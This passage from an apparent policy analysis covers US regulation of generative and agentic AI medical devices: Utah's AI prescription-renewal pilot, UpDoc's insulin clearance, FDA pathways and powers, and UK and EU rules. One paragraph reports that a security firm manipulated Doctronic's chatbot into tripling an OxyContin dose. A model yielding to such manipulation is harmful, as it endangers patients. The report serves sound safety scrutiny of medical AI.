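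Utah has allowed AI to act more independently on a simpler task. In January 2026 the state and Doctronic announced a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The software checks the patient's prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and sends approved renewals to a pharmacy. It covers about 190 common drugs but excludes opioid painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The pilot operates under an agreement with Utah's AI office, which can relax state rules for companies testing a product. It relies on the state's authority over medical practice, not on FDA authorization.

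Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The software could then issue renewals in that class without a doctor approving each one. If the doctors found no harmful errors in those 250, the true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 1.2%. Doctronic had also told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That result is encouraging but only partly relevant, because deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

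Renewals are a sensible place to start, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and patients can be harmed when their pills run out. The main danger is a change since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys, that the patient doesn't mention and the records don't show.

Deliberate manipulation is another danger. In early 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that it had got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a dose of OxyContin, an opioid. The Utah pilot excludes that drug, and the test didn't show that anyone could obtain a false renewal. Still, the result is a reason to put an agent's limits in ordinary software that users can't change through conversation.

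In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds high-risk medical research, announced a more ambitious program called ADVOCATE. It aims to develop an agent that can care for people with heart failure and other heart disease around the clock, including by adjusting their medicines, and a second agent to supervise the first. Unlike the Utah pilot, the program is meant to lead to FDA authorization. It is still at an early stage, so there are no patient outcomes yet.

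A supervising agent in such a system would have a harder task than one that reviews conversations afterwards, because to prevent harm it must recognize a bad dose before the order reaches the pharmacy. It would also need its own access to the patient's results. If it read only the first agent's summary, it would miss the same errors as the doctor who sees "potassium normal".

### What commenters want for agentic devices

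The American Medical Association has taken the firmest position on autonomy. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted policies calling for AI to be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", and for physicians to oversee any patient care that involves AI. Taken literally, these policies would rule out the later stage of the Utah pilot. On 16 October, three days before the FDA's deadline, the AMA also released a governance framework for agentic AI (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*).

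Vaidya reports that provider groups want developers held responsible for how devices perform. The AMA's position is in tension with that, because a doctor who must approve every action will probably share the blame for the ones that go wrong, even if there were too many requests to review carefully. Doctors who want both oversight and protection from liability have good reason to ask for limits on how many approvals a product can require.

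The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is more open to devices that act. It thinks the two-axis framework suits even "systems that can initiate clinical orders". It asks the FDA to trace how a device's output leads to clinical action, which is reasonable when the device gives a single answer. But an agent may make several clinical decisions before anyone sees its work, so the sponsor would have to show which safeguard applies to each decision.

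Innolitics expects the FDA to scrutinize multistep autonomy and tool use more closely, but thinks a limited, supervised agent could already reach the market through a 510(k) or De Novo request. Vakili, whose company has done so, praised the discussion paper and told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies could face a patchwork of regulations. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is an example of how such a patchwork might begin.

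Extra tests for agents seem justified, but it would be better to base them on whether the software can change something outside the conversation, such as a prescription, an appointment or the settings of an insulin pump, than on whether a company calls its product agentic. Software that changes a pump's settings in a single step would need the checkpoints, while a system that takes 20 steps to search the literature and then shows a doctor its answer could do without most of them.

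## Whether existing pathways and powers fit generative AI

Unless Congress passes a new law, the FDA will have to judge agents and chatbots through the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes, which developed around products that change slowly and have fixed functions. UpDoc's clearance is the best evidence so far of how generative AI fits 510(k), the most common of these routes.

### The UpDoc clearance

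FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for K253281 describes UpDoc's software, a prescription product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician uses a web portal to set each patient's type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides how the software should respond to non-emergency high or low blood sugar. Patients report their readings, meals, symptoms and doses by voice or text or by typing them in, and a glucose meter can also send the readings. The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings.

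Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* uses a patent to explain what the language model does. The model gets an agenda for the conversation, a list of things the patient may be trying to do, and blanks to fill in. If a patient said, "I was 162 this morning and I took my twenty last night," the model would record a glucose reading of 162 and a dose of 20 units. A fixed algorithm would then apply the clinician's rule, perhaps adding two units, and the model would pass on the instruction. The law firm Steptoe describes the same split between the model and the algorithm.

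The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin system. The FDA found that the two products had the same intended use, users, settings and prescription status, and the only difference in its comparison table is the list of insulins each supports. UpDoc did not need a clinical study. It submitted usability tests with patients and clinicians, and software documentation at the level the FDA then reserved for products whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The summary never mentions a language model. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally written for lung function calculators.

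The fixed algorithm prevents the model from inventing a dosing rule. But if the model records 214 when the patient said 114, the algorithm will calculate the dose from the wrong number. The model could also misstate the dose when it passes on the instruction. The summary gives no error rates for either step. FDA reviewers may have seen some, since a summary leaves out most of what a sponsor submits.

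The FDA also authorized a change control plan that lets UpDoc add new insulins, carbohydrate counting, languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and new ways to enter data. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, and the updated software must pass every test. The plan doesn't cover replacing the language model, so if the supplier retired the model, UpDoc would have to decide whether the swap was significant enough to need a new 510(k).

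### Whether a generative AI device is already on the market

The health department's spokesperson said in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device. Yet UpDoc calls its product the first FDA-cleared platform with patient-facing language models, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, six months after the FDA granted it.

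Both statements can be true. The FDA compared one dose calculator with another, and patients can use UpDoc's calculator by typing in their readings, so the agency may not regard the model as integral to the device. But MedTech Dive overstates the case when it writes that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, because for patients who report by voice, the model supplies the numbers that determine the dose. The FDA has cleared a device in which patients talk to a language model, but apparently none that relies on a generative model for the medical judgment.

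Software that drafts radiology reports may be the first to do that. Three companies have received breakthrough designations for it in 2026:

- Cognita in March, for a chest X-ray model that made reading 18% more efficient in preliminary data, as reported by Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*
- Aidoc in June, for First Read, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)
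- Harrison.ai in late November, according to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)

None of these designations allows a company to sell its device. Aidoc did receive clearance in 2026 for triage software built on a foundation model, and the consultancy IntuitionLabs lists that clearance among landmark authorizations. But a foundation model isn't necessarily generative. Software that only moves a scan up the queue produces a flag, which testers can check against the right answers much as they do with older AI.

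### Substantial equivalence when a product does many tasks

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports 86 AI authorizations that quarter, of which 84 were 510(k)s, two were De Novos and none was a PMA.

A sponsor may cite several predicates for a product that combines several functions. The sponsor of a diabetes assistant could cite UpDoc for insulin doses and another product for finding eye disease in photographs. But under FDA guidance from 2014, a sponsor can't take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. The sponsor of a symptom chatbot couldn't cite an old questionnaire for the intended use and UpDoc for the language model.

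The American Hospital Association complains that the 510(k) process "caps the number of indications" a company can seek at one time, 24x7 reports. The law sets no such cap, but each added use needs a predicate and its own tests, which may have much the same effect on a company that wants to launch a broad product.

No list of functions can cover everything people may ask a chatbot. In a 510(k) review, the FDA must by law base a device's intended use on its proposed labeling. If people are likely to use the device for something else that could harm them, the agency can require a warning on the label. Such a warning is weak protection with a chatbot, because someone who asks an insulin assistant about chest pain probably hasn't read the label. Testing whether the device refuses the question or sends the person to emergency care would be more useful.

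The FDA can ask for such tests if a device's technology differs from the predicate's. It must also decide whether the difference raises new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. With d-Nav and UpDoc, the main question is whether the software correctly applies a rule that a clinician chose. If a language model chose the dose, reviewers would have to ask how it handles messages that nobody tested and whether it would choose the same dose if given the same information again. Those are new kinds of questions, so the FDA would probably refuse a 510(k) and direct the sponsor to De Novo.

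UpDoc's design therefore fits the route well, but developers can't easily copy it for other products. Insulin adjustment has simple written rules that an algorithm can apply, while no comparable rules cover all the possible causes of tiredness.

UpDoc's software can now serve as a predicate. Covington observes that FDA policy on earlier AI developed through precedent. UpDoc's precedent shows competitors that a fixed dosing algorithm helped, but not how accurately the model had to understand patients. Competitors may also try to give the model slightly more to do with each new product. One product might let it decide when to alert the clinician, and the next might let it choose between two dosing rules. The FDA would need to notice when these small steps had produced a device that makes its own medical decisions.

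### What a first De Novo could require of its successors

IDx-DR is a good precedent for using De Novo for autonomous AI. The FDA authorized it through that pathway in 2018 to check photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting them. The special controls require clinical performance data, tests with users and a protocol for identifying technical changes that could affect safety. Competitors later reached the market through 510(k)s by meeting the same controls.

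For the first chatbot that tells people where to seek care, the FDA could write special controls that require:

- a test of the finished device on a minimum number of emergencies, with an upper limit on the plausible miss rate
- a study of whether ordinary users take the right action after using it
- repeated benchmarking and review of real conversations, with alarm thresholds set in advance
- a fixed model version, and tests before any replacement

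The law lists postmarket surveillance as a possible special control, so the FDA could use De Novo to require much of the monitoring the paper describes for the first chatbot and every later one of its type.

The controls could be worded too narrowly or too vaguely. If the first sponsor's product retrieves answers from a medical library, a control that required retrieval would exclude a safer design that worked differently. A control that required only "acceptable performance" would leave each reviewer to decide what that meant. The FDA should probably specify what sponsors must measure and how precisely, and leave the design to them. It should also consider the first sponsor's commercial interest in controls that its own product meets easily and its rivals' products don't.

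Each De Novo classification covers one device type, so controls for triage chatbots wouldn't apply to drug dose calculators, even if both used the same language model. To add requirements for conversation to an existing type such as UpDoc's, the FDA would have to amend that type's classification through a public process.

### When a device would need full approval

A device will likely need a PMA if it could do grave harm and the FDA can't write special controls that give reasonable assurance of safety. An agent that starts clot-dissolving treatment for strokes on its own is a strong candidate. So is the heart failure agent that ARPA-H wants to develop, unless its designers confine it to fixed rules as UpDoc did.

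Severity alone doesn't determine a device's class, as the Class II insulin software shows. Its engineers can list the main ways its dosing algorithm might fail and test each one, but nobody can write a complete list for an agent that plans treatment on its own.

A PMA application must include a full statement of the device's components and how it works. A sponsor that rents its model may be unable to provide this unless the model's developer cooperates, so a Foundation Model Device Master File would be most useful here. Frequent updates would also require frequent supplements, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a change control plan can remove the need for them if the device remains safe and effective.

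The PMA route gives the FDA its strongest powers after launch. The agency can attach conditions to an approval and can withdraw it if new evidence shows that the device is unsafe. But companies have little reason to choose a slower, more expensive route when a narrower design may qualify for a 510(k).

### Powers the framework would need

Lenz thinks the paper's premarket ideas fit existing processes but its postmarket ideas may need new authorities. That is broadly right, although the FDA has more power over monitoring than Lenz suggests.

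| What the FDA would need to do | What present law offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Order monitoring | Special controls, PMA conditions and surveillance orders | No general duty for every generative device |
| Require periodic re-testing | Special controls and PMA conditions | A 510(k) clearance doesn't expire |
| Act on silent updates | New 510(k)s for significant changes, and recalls | The sponsor may not know about the change |
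| Get information from model developers | Refusal to authorize a device without it | No clear power to demand it from the developer |

**Monitoring.** Under section 522 of the Act, the FDA can order surveillance of a Class II or III device whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. A chatbot that advises on chest pain would probably qualify, but one that advises on mild rashes might not. The manufacturer has up to 15 months to begin surveillance, and the FDA generally can't require more than 36 months of it unless the manufacturer agrees. That timetable suits a hip implant, but a chatbot might have gone through two models before surveillance started, so special controls that apply from the first day would work better.

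A special control or a PMA condition could require a device to be re-tested even if its design hasn't changed. The FDA would find it much harder to defend an expiry date on clearances, like the renewals in Bergman's licensing plan. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency was wrong to reverse its clearance of a knee implant without following the procedure for reclassifying devices. If the FDA can't freely take back a clearance, it would struggle to argue that one lapses automatically. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the statute.

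FDA rules require a new 510(k) when a sponsor's device is "about to be" significantly changed. That wording fits changes the sponsor plans. If a supplier alters the model without notice, the sponsor may learn of it weeks later from a falling test score. By then the device could be on sale in a form the FDA never cleared, and the sponsor would be responsible. The agency can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability of death or serious harm, but it first needs evidence, which will usually come from the sponsor's own monitoring.

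**Information from developers.** The legal definition of a device includes its components, so the FDA could argue that it covers a foundation model inside a device. However, the FDA's quality regulation exempts companies that only make components. The FDA could try to change that regulation, but a developer would reply that it never intended its general-purpose model for a medical device. In practice, the FDA can press the sponsor by refusing to authorize its device without the necessary information. This pressure may work if the developer wants the sponsor's business, but a small sponsor could lose access to the best models.

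Stretching existing powers has also become riskier for the FDA. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so a company that challenged a novel special control would now have a better chance of winning in court.

### The precertification pilot

The FDA has reached the limits of its powers over software before. In 2017 it started a precertification pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. The agency would assess how well a company developed and tested software, then give its products a lighter review before launch and monitor their performance afterwards. In 2018 three Democratic senators questioned whether the FDA had the authority to do this.

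In its final report, published in September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach wasn't practical under its existing powers. It thought fast-changing devices could benefit from a new system of regulation, but said this would require legislation.

Like the trade in Question 18, the pilot offered less scrutiny before launch in return for more afterwards. But precertification relied on the quality of the company, whereas under the 2026 paper the FDA would still evaluate each device. The law already requires evidence about devices, so the new premarket ideas have a firmer basis, and the pilot's failure doesn't show that the whole 2026 framework needs a new law. It does raise doubts about the parts that depend on sponsors continuing to supply data after launch.

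In October 2024, two years after the report, the FDA again said that its legal framework might not accommodate generative AI. DiAngelo (2024) writes in *What does the advent of generative AI mean* that the agency's existing frameworks may be at "their breaking point".

### Whether Congress should add powers

After the FDA's November 2024 meeting, AdvaMed's imaging division called the current framework "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI, Al-Faruque reports. It argued that sponsors already have to show how they control variation in a device's output, and that adding regulatory powers before anyone has identified a gap could hinder progress. It also doubted that outside testing laboratories would understand the clinical context well enough to evaluate AI products.

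The argument about order is sensible, since Congress could easily write rules for outdated technology. But there is already an identifiable gap concerning the foundation model's developer, and AdvaMed's members may not be neutral about it. 24x7 reports that the board behind the group's 2025 AI policy roadmap included representatives of Microsoft and Google, which develop foundation models, as well as of device makers such as Siemens and Philips.

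The American College of Radiology told the FDA at about the same time that premarket evaluation needs significant adaptation and that "expanded statutory authorities may be necessary." It wanted controls to depend on a device's clinical impact, its users' qualifications and their ability to step in before an error affects care. It also asked for validation at each site, minimum standards for the diversity of training data, and draft guidance on foundation models with risk-based tiers of oversight. According to Craven, Patel and Blumenthal went further in March 2026, calling present device frameworks "ill equipped" to evaluate generative AI.

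The FDA could do much of what the radiologists want without a new law. It could write guidance on foundation models now, and could require site-specific validation through special controls. Making developers disclose their training data would be harder. The radiologists' dispute with AdvaMed is therefore partly about how strictly the FDA should use its existing powers.

Congress's next obvious opportunity to act is the renewal of the law that lets the FDA collect fees from device companies, which expires at the end of September 2027. Congress has often used such renewals to make other changes to device law. A narrow amendment could require suppliers of models used in authorized devices to give notice of changes and answer the FDA's questions.

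The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, deals with a different problem. It would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if both the FDA and the state concerned authorize it. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### When a device practices medicine

That bill addresses the division of power between the FDA and the states, which license doctors and decide who may practice medicine. Brigid Bondoc is concerned about the word "competency" because federal and state authority could overlap. She told Law360 that a state's restrictions on practicing medicine don't necessarily exclude devices, so the FDA could regulate a product as a device while a state treated it as practicing medicine (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

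If the FDA authorized software to prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor's involvement, federal law would still require a prescription from a practitioner licensed to prescribe, and a state could decide that software doesn't qualify. The FDA's authorization would mean that the device was reasonably safe and effective for that use, but it wouldn't be a license to prescribe, even if the evaluation were called a competency assessment.

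Federal device law overrides some state requirements. The Supreme Court has given PMA devices much more protection from state law than devices cleared through a 510(k), but those cases involved injured patients suing manufacturers. It is uncertain how a court would treat a state licensing law applied to software.

Less autonomous products can face the same issue. After UpDoc announced its clearance, the law firm McGuireWoods warned organizations using clinical AI that they should address human oversight and practice-of-medicine concerns as well as FDA rules.

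The conflict has already begun within Utah's state government. One office approved the pilot that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, but the state's medical licensing board has reportedly recommended suspending it immediately because of risks to patients, according to Mondaq. The board argues that only licensed doctors can prescribe and renew medicine, Law360 reports.

States have also moved against consumer chatbots. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, whose users talk with AI characters, and Mondaq treats the case as an example of a state acting where the FDA has not. If a chatbot diagnoses a patient, a state may consider that the unlicensed practice of medicine, and the FDA may consider the software a medical device.

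Chris Robertson, who teaches law and public health at Boston University, told Law360 that Congress had clearly given the FDA authority over such chatbots and that the agency was choosing not to use it. If he is right, giving the agency new powers would do little for people who use the chatbots. His argument is stronger for chatbots sold for health than for general assistants, whose intended use is harder to establish.

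### The British and European approaches

Officials from the FDA and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) spoke at The MedTech Conference in Boston on 20 October 2026, the day after the FDA's comment period closed. They discussed their efforts to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The discussion suggests that both agencies see room for improvement, but a streamlined framework could mean anything from better guidance under current law to a new route to market.

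Britain has more freedom to redesign its rules because it is already replacing them. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MHRA’s Tallon says agency wants risk-proportionate device, AI regulation* that MHRA chief executive Lawrence Tallon said his agency had learned from the troubled introduction of the EU's device regulations and wanted rules proportionate to risk. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to shape recommendations on regulating AI in health care, with members from Google and Microsoft as well as American experts. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a program for trying out AI devices under its supervision, and has funding for a third phase, according to Yeo (2026) in *MHRA’s Commatteo Points To Pivotal Period For AI Regulation And Airlock 3*.

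Britain plans to rely partly on the FDA's decisions too. PMLive reported in 2025 that devices with FDA authorization would get faster access to the British market through new routes expected in 2027. Companies would avoid a second full review, but if the FDA authorized a chatbot on too little evidence, British patients could be exposed to it as well.

The EU relies more on detailed legislation. Government-designated private organizations called notified bodies review most medical software. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally at least Class IIa, and rises to Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. This rule ties a device's legal class to the severity of possible harm much more directly than the FDA's chart does. European certificates also last no more than five years, so EU law already includes the kind of renewal that a 510(k) lacks. In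 December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews as part of a plan to simplify the rules.

The EU has the most power over foundation model developers. Its AI Act already requires them to document their models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand further information and fine developers that don't comply. The FDA would have to get similar information through a voluntary master file or through the sponsor.
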